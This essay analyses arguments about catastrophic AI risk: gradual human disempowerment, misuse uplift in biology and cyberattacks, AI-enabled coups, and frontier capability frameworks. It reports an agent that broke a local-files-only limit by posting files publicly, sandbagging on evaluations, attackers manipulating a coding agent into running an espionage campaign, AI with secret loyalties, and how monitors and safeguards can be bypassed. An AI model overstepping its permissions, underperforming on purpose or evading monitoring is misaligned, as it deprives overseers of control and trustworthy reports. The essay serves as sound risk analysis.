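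In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh consider only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against technologies and changed how others used them.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose AI directly removes 10 per cent of human influence over each of the economy, the state and culture. Each percentage point lost in one of them costs a further *k* points in each of the other two, while resistance wins back *r* points. The total loss L in each is then

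L = 10 + 2kL − rL, which means L = 10 / (1 − 2k + r)

| Spillover (k) | Total loss without resistance | Total loss with resistance (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 0.40 | 50 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 0.45 | 100 per cent | 20 per cent |

With strong spillover, the same initial loss ends in total disempowerment or in a moderate setback, depending on how strongly people resist.

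Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and organise. They answer that limits on AI would be expensive, so companies would try to evade them, and countries that adopted them alone would fall behind. They also expect automated security forces to make protest less effective. If so, *r* would shrink as people lost influence, and resistance would work best early, when people had the least to complain about. Christiano similarly argues that people really would be getting richer for a while, and that there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

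Early resistance is still possible. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. Such conflict might halt the loss of control or do great damage of its own.

### Voluntary handover and lists of capabilities

The researcher Matthew Barnett thinks people worry too much about capabilities such as situational awareness. He sees the main risk as people voluntarily handing over control as they build AI into the economy, which makes the ability to do economically valuable work the most important capability. In his view, AI could gain control without a coup, though a coup is possible, and people should concentrate on managing the handover responsibly.

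Barnett is right that a safety test of one system could miss this danger entirely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control would have to happen later, when society uses AI. But handing over a task is harmless if people can take it back, as a company does when it changes accountants. The listed capabilities affect whether people can take a task back, since a persuasive AI could talk its users out of reducing its role.

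"Voluntary" also describes each company's decision to automate better than it describes the combined result in the production web, an economy without people that nobody chooses.

The process may begin before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, they could displace other workers and make such work more common, even though every team includes a person.

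Carlsmith's definition of APS systems would miss this too, because it covers only AI systems that can plan and have strategic awareness. Critics of the definition point out that people can supply both, so a catastrophe doesn't require an agentic AI. One could answer that the people and the AI together then form an APS system. That answer works when someone directs the AI to seek power, but it works less well for the production web, where each manager plans for one company and nobody plans the disaster.

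### Attempts to model and measure it

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital, as well as the share of major company decisions that AI makes. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. One part subtracts AI's weighted share of cultural production from 1. If AI made 80 per cent of music and 20 per cent of news, and both counted equally, the score would be

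1 − (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5

Other parts cover who chooses what audiences see, how much time people spend with AI instead of one another, and how varied AI's output is. These figures could show a trend, but a society might score well on them even if its human producers wrote only what an algorithm rewarded.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose skills they stop using. It cites a finding that doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to examine patients' bowels became 21 per cent worse at detecting growths without it. In the model, people keep their abilities until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then quickly become dependent on AI. Requiring them to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability. The threshold depends on the assumptions used, and losing a skill is different from losing control of a government. But people who can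 no longer do a job will find it harder to take it back from AI.

Wealth can also hide a loss of control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who loses control by relying on an AI's advice. It rejects the measure of power that Turner and colleagues used in their theorems, partly because someone who received large rewards regardless of what they did would score highly without having any influence over what happens. A citizen living comfortably on a share of AI profits could be in that position.

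Even a good measure of people's present influence would not show whether they could recover what they had lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. It adds that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. City dwellers, for example, depend completely on farmers for food, but the farmers depend on them for machinery, medicine and money.

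## Misuse arguments built on uplift in a single field

Misuse, unlike gradual loss of control, always involves someone who intends harm, and that person supplies much of what a limited AI would lack in a takeover. The attacker already has a goal, so the argument doesn't need the motive premise. The attacker can also judge the AI's answers, find equipment, hire help and change a plan that isn't working. An attack can kill many people without leaving anyone in lasting control, so the success premise only has to cover one attack.

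Misuse arguments therefore work better than takeover arguments when restated in terms of specific capabilities. The reasoning holds if we replace "general intelligence" with "expert advice on viruses" or "skill at breaking into computers", but it still needs evidence that AI helps attackers much more than their existing tools do.

### A drug-discovery program

The drug-discovery system that researchers repurposed to design potential chemical weapons was narrow. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022) describes how the work began as a thought experiment. The software needed only hours to design thousands of compounds at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX, according to *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022).

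It is less clear how much this would help an attacker. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the result a "computational proof", meaning that the toxicity was predicted. Von Csefalvay's reply, *A different shade of grey* (2022), objects that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. Someone who can't make a known agent gains little from a list of new ones. A new design adds to the danger only if it is easier to make or use than existing agents, or does more damage, and predicted toxicity doesn't show whether it is easier to make.

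### Uplift and expected harm

Uplift compares an attacker's chance of success with AI to the chance with a baseline, such as the internet alone or the AI models that people already have. The choice of baseline can change the result, and measuring against existing models can hide a large cumulative increase. If each of ten successive models makes an attacker 20 per cent more likely to succeed than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but the tenth makes success about six times as likely as it was at the start (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

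Even a large uplift may matter little if success was almost impossible to begin with. The expected harm over some period is

expected harm = A × p × H

where A is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm from a success. AI can change all three, as these invented figures show:

| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths |
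|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 10 | 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 10 |
| Novices with fivefold uplift | 10 | 0.5 per cent | 1,000 | 50 |
| Novices with fivefold uplift, which tempts more people to try | 40 | 0.5 per cent | 1,000 | 200 |
| One expert without AI | 1 | 10 per cent | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| One expert whose worst possible attack AI makes ten times as deadly | 1 | 10 per cent | 100,000 | 10,000 |

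AI that helps novices increases the number of people who can do what experts already can, while AI that helps experts may increase the worst harm anyone can do. Testing for one effect reveals little about the other, and either could account for more of the risk, depending on how many novices would try to cause harm.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares many weak actors with a few powerful ones, all of whom must complete a chain of steps to carry out an attack. Powerful actors were the more likely source of an attack, but according to the abstract, weak actors can quickly overtake them as the number of steps falls. For example, suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for every powerful one, and that a powerful actor completes each step 90 per cent of the time and a weak one 30 per cent. If each attempts a ten-step attack once, the expected number of successes is 0.35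 for the powerful actor and 0.006 for all the weak ones together. With three steps, the figures are 0.73 and 27. An AI that took over several steps could therefore change which actors are most dangerous, as well as how dangerous they are.

The number of attempts, A, is hard to predict. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare and weak mostly because of technical limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. If so, easier access would raise A as well as p, but A would rise much less if bioterrorism has been rare mainly because few people want to commit it.

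### A randomised trial with novices

The best evidence about novices comes from an experiment in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Seventy-six of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use leading language models from mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

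Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks in the core sequence, so AI had no detectable effect on the main outcome. It may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

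Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore more than double the chance of success, or reduce it.

These results surprised many people. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed before the results had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The low success rates made the trial less informative. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

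Results from computer-based tests are much more alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI scored 28 per cent on a virology troubleshooting test, while leading experts averaged 22 per cent. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own, so the novices seem to have lowered their models' scores.

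The laboratory trial shows some of the reasons. Joe Torres, one of its authors, told the newspaper that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice may not recognise that such an answer is wrong or know what to ask next. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and those who used AI more were no more likely to grow the cells successfully.

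The models' mistakes may have mattered as much as the participants' inexperience. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026), by researchers at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing anything by hand. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 ended up with a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) completed the task.

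That figure may be too optimistic for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the laboratory. But it suggests that better advice could have helped, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. One of the trial's authors, in a post for METR (2026), notes that companies released four new leading models during the trial, and proposes running a new trial about every six months. The completed trial cost $1.9 million, but the author thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

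### Why uplift figures can't simply be multiplied

A real attack would have many steps, so it is tempting to multiply the uplift at each one. If AI makes each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it makes all five together

1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 times as likely

Raising both ends of the trial's interval to the fifth power gives a range from about 0.2 (0.74⁵) to about 123 (2.62⁵). On this calculation, AI could make an attack anywhere from about five times less likely to succeed to more than a hundred times more likely.

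This range is so wide partly because it rests on the assumption that AI's unknown effect is the same at every step. If the effect varied independently from step to step, high and low values would partly cancel out, and the range would be roughly 1.3 to 22. We can't tell from the trial which assumption is closer to the truth for a real attack.

Multiplying uplift figures is valid only if each figure describes people who have completed all the earlier steps, and the 1.42 figure does not. Hong and colleagues' model also directly estimated the uplift for the whole core sequence at 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), whereas multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks would have given 2.9. The tasks are not independent, because someone who is careful and patient will tend to do better at every task, with or without AI.

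Uplift is also limited on tasks at which people often succeed already. In the internet group, 55.3 per cent grew the cells, so even perfect advice could have raised the success rate for that task by a factor of only 1.8.

A large uplift in the laboratory need not produce an equally large increase in risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That would make sense if, for example, the uplift applied to a quarter of the present risk, because 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The rest might come from accidents, or from people skilled enough to manage without AI.

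### An espionage campaign that AI mostly carried out

AI can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, whereas in biology somebody still has to do the laboratory work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation the company detected in mid-September. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into working for them, and it automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work of breaking in and collecting data, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government bodies. Anthropic attributed it with "high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state.

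Here the humans set the goal and chose the victims. AI mainly saved them labour, which could increase the number of attempts. If people still had to do 10 to 20 per cent of the work and their time was the only limit, the same team could run at most five to ten times as many operations.

The campaign shows that attackers are making serious use of AI, but not how much uplift it gave them, because there was no comparison group. A state with skilled hackers might have broken into the same organisations without AI, only more slowly. The account also comes from the company whose product the attackers used. Stealing secrets is serious, but it is far from a catastrophe. To cause one through sabotage, an attacker would also need access to a target that couldn't be repaired quickly and whose failure would kill people.

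### Hands-on skill and materials as bottlenecks

Critics of the biological argument often say that information was never the main obstacle. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, accepts that AI helps with research and planning, but points out that most of the remaining work is physical. It requires facilities, materials and "tacit knowledge", which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In Olvera's example, seven steps each have a 50 per cent chance of success, so the chance of completing all seven is less than 1 per cent. AI that made one step certain would only double that chance.

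That calculation allows one try at each step. With three independent tries, the chance of completing a step rises to 87.5 per cent, and the chance of completing all seven to about 39 per cent. Repeated tries could therefore matter more than advice. But participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had unlimited tries for eight weeks, and very few completed even the core sequence. The trial also made their work easier by providing the laboratory and materials and treating the tasks separately. A real attacker's failures might use up scarce supplies or attract attention.

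In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues question how much inexperience protects against misuse. They divide tacit knowledge by how long it takes to learn. They think a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require it. As evidence that beginners can learn the basics, they cite the 7,500 students who enter a synthetic biology competition each year.

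The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had not expected, but very few people in either group completed the harder tasks. The competition students are weaker evidence because many of them presumably have teachers and a working laboratory.

Warnings about amateurs are also much older than language models. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, quotes a 2003 prediction that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and treats the idea that amateur biology would equip bioterrorists as a myth. Two decades of premature warnings are a reason for caution about new ones, but earlier amateurs had no assistant that could answer questions about their own failed experiments.

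### Whether the information is already public

In April 2026, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies said several chatbots had given them detailed information on turning pathogens into weapons. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks.

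How much uplift an attacker gets depends on more than whether each fact is public. A novice has to know which facts matter, find them among millions of pages and see how they fit together. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Someone using a search engine would have had to think of those questions first. The right baseline is what people can achieve with public information, which Hong and colleagues measured with their internet group.

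Relman's experience does not measure uplift either, because he was already expert enough to recognise a good answer and he did not try to carry out the plan. It may be more relevant to how AI could help other experts. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, another EA Forum post, argues that AI will help experts become dangerous before it helps novices do so, and that help for experts matters more for existential risk. The METR post warns that trials with expert teams would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and original research has no established protocol to judge it against.

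The focus on novices may distort priorities as well as measurements. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson's view that attention to the lone virus terrorist leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Such groups can pay for facilities and assemble a team, so AI might only need to fill one gap in their knowledge.

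### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same AI. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and will try to prevent AI from being used in weapons. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports £100 million in government funding and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the formula, screening and policing reduce A and p, while vaccines and treatment reduce H. If AI doubled attackers' chance of success and halved the harm from each successful attack, expected harm would stay the same.

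There is no reason to expect the two effects to be equal in size or to occur at the same time. A company can install a software fix in hours once it has one, but a health service has to test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. According to SFist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers biological weapons the greatest concern partly because they are so hard to defend against. Defence also depends on politics, and SFist reports that the Trump administration has cut some biodefence funding and left important posts empty.

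Defenders may fare better in cybersecurity, where they can look for flaws first, but an attacker can still choose the organisation that is slowest to install fixes.

### AI-enabled coups

The claim that misuse needs only a narrow AI is harder to defend for coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group could use AI to seize power. Taking over a country normally requires the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who may refuse or warn others. AI that did their work would remove this obstacle.

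Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone who helped build a widely used system might give it a secret loyalty. Or the leaders of an AI company might keep its most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, hacking and weapons design.

A small calculation shows why the number of helpers matters. Suppose that each human participant has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot, independently of the rest. The chance that a plot with N participants stays secret is

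0.99ᴺ

If each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a plot, the chance that nobody does is about 0.7 per cent with 500 participants and about 82 per cent with 20. AI could therefore turn a hopeless conspiracy into a promising one without outthinking anyone, provided that it could do the work of the other 480 people and did not expose the plot itself.

That work includes guarding buildings, monitoring opponents, running ministries and keeping electricity and food supplies going, so the argument again depends on AI having a broad range of skills. Those skills can be spread across several systems, as they can in gradual loss of control, and the plotters can combine the systems themselves. They also don't need to replace everyone, since many officials may go on working for whoever seems to be in charge, and past coups have often relied on this. The restated claim is that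 AI could replace enough of the people whose refusal would stop a coup. This requires much more than skill in one field, though much less than general intelligence in one machine.

A coup could also lead to a takeover by AI. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with power and would have few people left to keep those systems under control. If the systems had goals of their own, they would be in a strong position to pursue them. If the systems instead handed power to the plotters as instructed, the commenter adds, that would be some evidence that they follow human instructions.

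### Catastrophe or existential catastrophe

Misuse in a single field could plausibly kill very large numbers of people, but it is much harder to show that such misuse could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nerve agents act over limited areas, and a society that lost its computer networks would suffer terribly but could rebuild them. A pathogen is the most plausible exception because it can spread by itself.

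The historical record is reassuring about natural disease. *Exaggerating the risks*, a sceptical series on existential risk, finds only one confirmed case in the fossil record of a disease driving a mammal species to extinction, a rat confined to Christmas Island. Humans live almost everywhere and can isolate themselves once they know about an outbreak. However, someone designing a disease might try to make it wipe out its hosts, which evolution doesn't select for.

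Here, raising the worst harm that someone could cause matters much more than increasing the number of capable novices. Specialised models are beginning to extend what experts can design. *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design complete viruses, 16 of which infected and killed bacteria. These viruses attack bacteria, not people, and skilled scientists had to make and test them. The work shows that a narrow model can help produce new viruses, but these are nowhere near a threat to the whole human species.

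An expected-harm calculation can make the threat of extinction look decisive even when it is very unlikely. If a successful biological attack had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, that chance alone would add 8,000 expected deaths per attack. No laboratory trial can distinguish a chance of one in a million from zero, or from one in a thousand. Hong and colleagues' trial can help estimate how many people could make a known virus, but it provides almost no evidence about extinction.

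A coup might do permanent damage without killing many people, if it led to a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Automated security forces would protect a dictator against mutiny, but the regime would still have to survive succession disputes and possible opposition from other countries. To make its power permanent and worldwide, it would need AI that could handle new threats in many fields for generations, which is far more than an attacker needs for a single disaster.

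## Whether lists of dangerous capabilities miss risks from generality

Evaluators can test a model's abilities with pathogens and cyberattacks separately. The leading AI companies now organise much of their safety work this way, using lists similar to the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues named in 2023. The usual objection is that a general system is dangerous because it can do things that no list includes.

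### How a list works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. The company names a capability, describes a level at which it makes severe harm more likely, tests its models for that level and requires safeguards for models that reach it. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI requires strong safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

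In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if, for example, it can attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish by itself. It is rated Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

Deciding whether a model has reached a level takes judgement as well as test scores. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its own tests and the opinions of experts, it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. Without waiting for proof, it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and kept many Astra workloads paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September, OpenAI placed the model,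 now called GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level.

The same month, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for help with new ones. CB-1 roughly corresponds to letting more people do what experts can already do, and CB-2 to raising the worst harm that anyone can do.

Anthropic's thresholds are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind has a similar document, the Frontier Safety Framework, and the European Union has a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show they comply with its AI law.

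| Document | Main capabilities or risks listed | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Five areas still under study, including long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, 2026) | Known and new chemical and biological weapons; automated research | Sabotage by AI that has wide access to sensitive systems |
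| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research | Reasoning that could help a model escape human oversight |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Any other systemic risk that the developer identifies |

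All four lists include biological weapons, but they differ on manipulation. Lists can also differ within one company. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. That framework has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

### A capability nobody listed

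OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. Evaluators must be able to measure the capability, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm. The harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

These criteria keep the main list short, but they exclude any danger that nobody knows how to measure, however serious it is. Gradual loss of control also fits them badly, because the harm builds up over years, and for much of that time people could still reverse it.

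OpenAI has also taken persuasion off its list. Its 2023 framework had a Critical level for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. In April 2025, the company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society but argues that OpenAI should still track it. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI can out-persuade elite debaters, which strengthens this criticism, although the effects they measured were far below the old Critical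 level.

A list of dangerous capabilities can miss a dangerous skill even in a narrow system. The imaginary program that redesigned mosquitoes would pass every test in the table, because it makes no weapons and manipulates no one. Breadth makes the problem much worse, because nobody can think through everything a language model does, as someone could in an afternoon for the mosquito program. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into any one category. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who would base policy on just three capabilities, expect that some of the weapons AI makes possible will be "unknown unknowns".

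### Harmless skills that are dangerous together

Suppose an AI office assistant can write invoices, work out from old emails who approves payments, and imitate a manager's style. A company might advertise each of these abilities as a feature, but together they are most of what someone needs to steal money from an employer.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. The number of ways to choose *k* skills from *n* is

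n! / [k! (n − k)!]

so ten skills give 45 pairs and 120 triples. If each test took a team one week, the ten skills would take ten weeks, and adding the pairs and triples would bring the total to 175 weeks, or more than three years. Twenty skills would give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Developers release new models every few months.

However, an evaluator can test for the harm instead of the combinations. If the assistant has all ten skills available and tries to steal money from a mock company, one test covers every pair and triple that could lead to theft. AISI's simulated network works like this, because its 32 steps require different skills in turn. The number of tests depends on how many harms the evaluator can think of. This approach helps a great deal with known dangers, but it can't reveal a combination that leads to a harm nobody has imagined.

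OpenAI does name one dangerous combination of capabilities. A model with High cyber skills and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction) might get past the company's monitoring and containment. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. Yet long-range autonomy has no threshold of its own because OpenAI is still studying it. OpenAI does require a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model is High or Critical in any tracked category.

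This way of missing a danger depends on generality in the sense of combined capabilities, but the capabilities need not all be in one system. A thief could use three separate programs and combine their results himself. Someone testing each program separately would correctly find nothing wrong with it.

### Skills that appear after the test

A model may already have a skill that testers fail to bring out, as GPT-3 did before people learned to prompt it to reason step by step. Weak testing alone can cause this, whether or not the model is general. Evaluators can allow for it by leaving a safety margin. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a score of 80, and better prompts and tools have added up to 15 points to earlier models after their release. A model that scores 60 in testing might reach 75, which is still safe. One that scores 70 might reach 85, so the developer should already treat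 it as dangerous.

The margin is based on past experience, so it could be too small if a new technique added, say, 30 points. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's answer is to find a test that overcomes this or, failing that, to assume the highest score the model could plausibly achieve.

Generality in the sense of learning is harder to deal with, because a system that learns in use can gain a skill between tests. The developer would have to test it repeatedly or test how fast it learns. Even if the underlying model doesn't change, an agent can gain skills by keeping notes or getting access to new tools.

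Harm can also occur before testing is finished. Agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any leading model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these would form a "safety case", a full argument with evidence, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it is hard to be as rigorous for AI, because new levels of capability bring new complexity.

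### Another route to the same end

Safeguards can block one way of doing something and leave others open. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident in which a group of agents had to complete a task using only local files. According to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express, the agents had trouble sharing their work, so one put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link. The agent could have done this without malice, because it had a task to finish and another way to share files.

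Each safeguard gives less protection when a system has more routes to harm. If a safeguard stops 95 per cent of attempts, a system with only one route has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on a single attempt. With ten routes, each protected by an equally good and independent safeguard, a system that tries each route once has about a 40 per cent chance of getting through at least one.

A system can also make up for a missing skill with other skills. Go programs that beat the best human players misjudged certain large encircled groups of stones, a weakness that amateurs could learn to exploit. The programs' other strengths made up for it, though an expert might have thought that nobody could play that well without judging such groups correctly. Testers could likewise assume that a dangerous task requires a skill that a system can do without.

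Of the four ways to miss a danger, this one depends most on generality. A program that can only hack may try a second server when it can't get into the first, just as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents found new tricks inside their game, but it won't phone the administrator and ask for the password. To do that, it would need skills in more than one field and would have to recognize that they serve the same goal. Separate tests of hacking and persuasion could measure both skills accurately without showing how readily a system switches between them.

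Some safeguards work without anyone first identifying a specific dangerous capability. OpenAI now runs detectors on the internal activity of its most capable models as they work, and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, whatever method the model uses. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of noticing something. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. However, a fast system can do a lot in an hour, and monitors of this kind are better at catching a break-in than gradual persuasion in a conversation.

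### The case for keeping lists

Defenders of lists can point out that companies revise them. In its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI promised to keep searching for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. In 2025 it divided its "model autonomy" category into three and moved one of them, AI self-improvement, onto the main list. In August 2026 it was rewriting the whole framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

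Revising a list of dangerous capabilities after a failure works well if the first failure is small. Although it criticises the 2025 version of the framework, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expects people to notice small-scale misuse of biology and hacking skills before large-scale misuse happens, at least when a company runs the model itself and can withdraw it. This is much less reassuring if anyone can download the model, and it doesn't help with a first critical try, where a failure can't be corrected afterwards. The company also decides what to revise. In 2025 OpenAI added self-improvement to its list and dropped persuasion, and no outsider had to agree to either change.

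A second defence is that many routes depend on a few shared abilities. If none of the 175 skills, pairs and triples could lead to a takeover without long-range planning, one good test of planning could replace 175 separate tests. Several of the areas that OpenAI is still studying are shared abilities, including long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. This argument is strong for takeover but weak for misuse, because the attacker can do the planning. The test would also have to measure how well a system plans, not just whether it can plan, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face could already do some planning.

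The remaining defence of lists is that "generality" is too vague to test. It is vaguer than "finds unknown flaws in well-defended systems", but items on lists can be vague too. According to the forum post, OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity refers to "automating" attacks, and so might miss a model that made human hackers far more productive without replacing them.

### Whether developers could measure generality

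In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a single general measure for the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If a model gives the *N* tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

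perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

A lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki uses perplexity because it could help developers anticipate capabilities that aren't on their lists. He thinks surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, so a fall in perplexity could warn developers to expect some without having to guess which. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, he wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* takes up the idea and calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

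Pachocki also lists the measure's weaknesses. Developers test their models on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible value, and small improvements near that limit may bring large gains in ability. The most serious weakness is that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore miss many of the skills that models gain after the first stage of training. It would also miss specialised systems, such as a model trained only on genomes, which would be bad at predicting ordinary text even if it could help design a dangerous virus.

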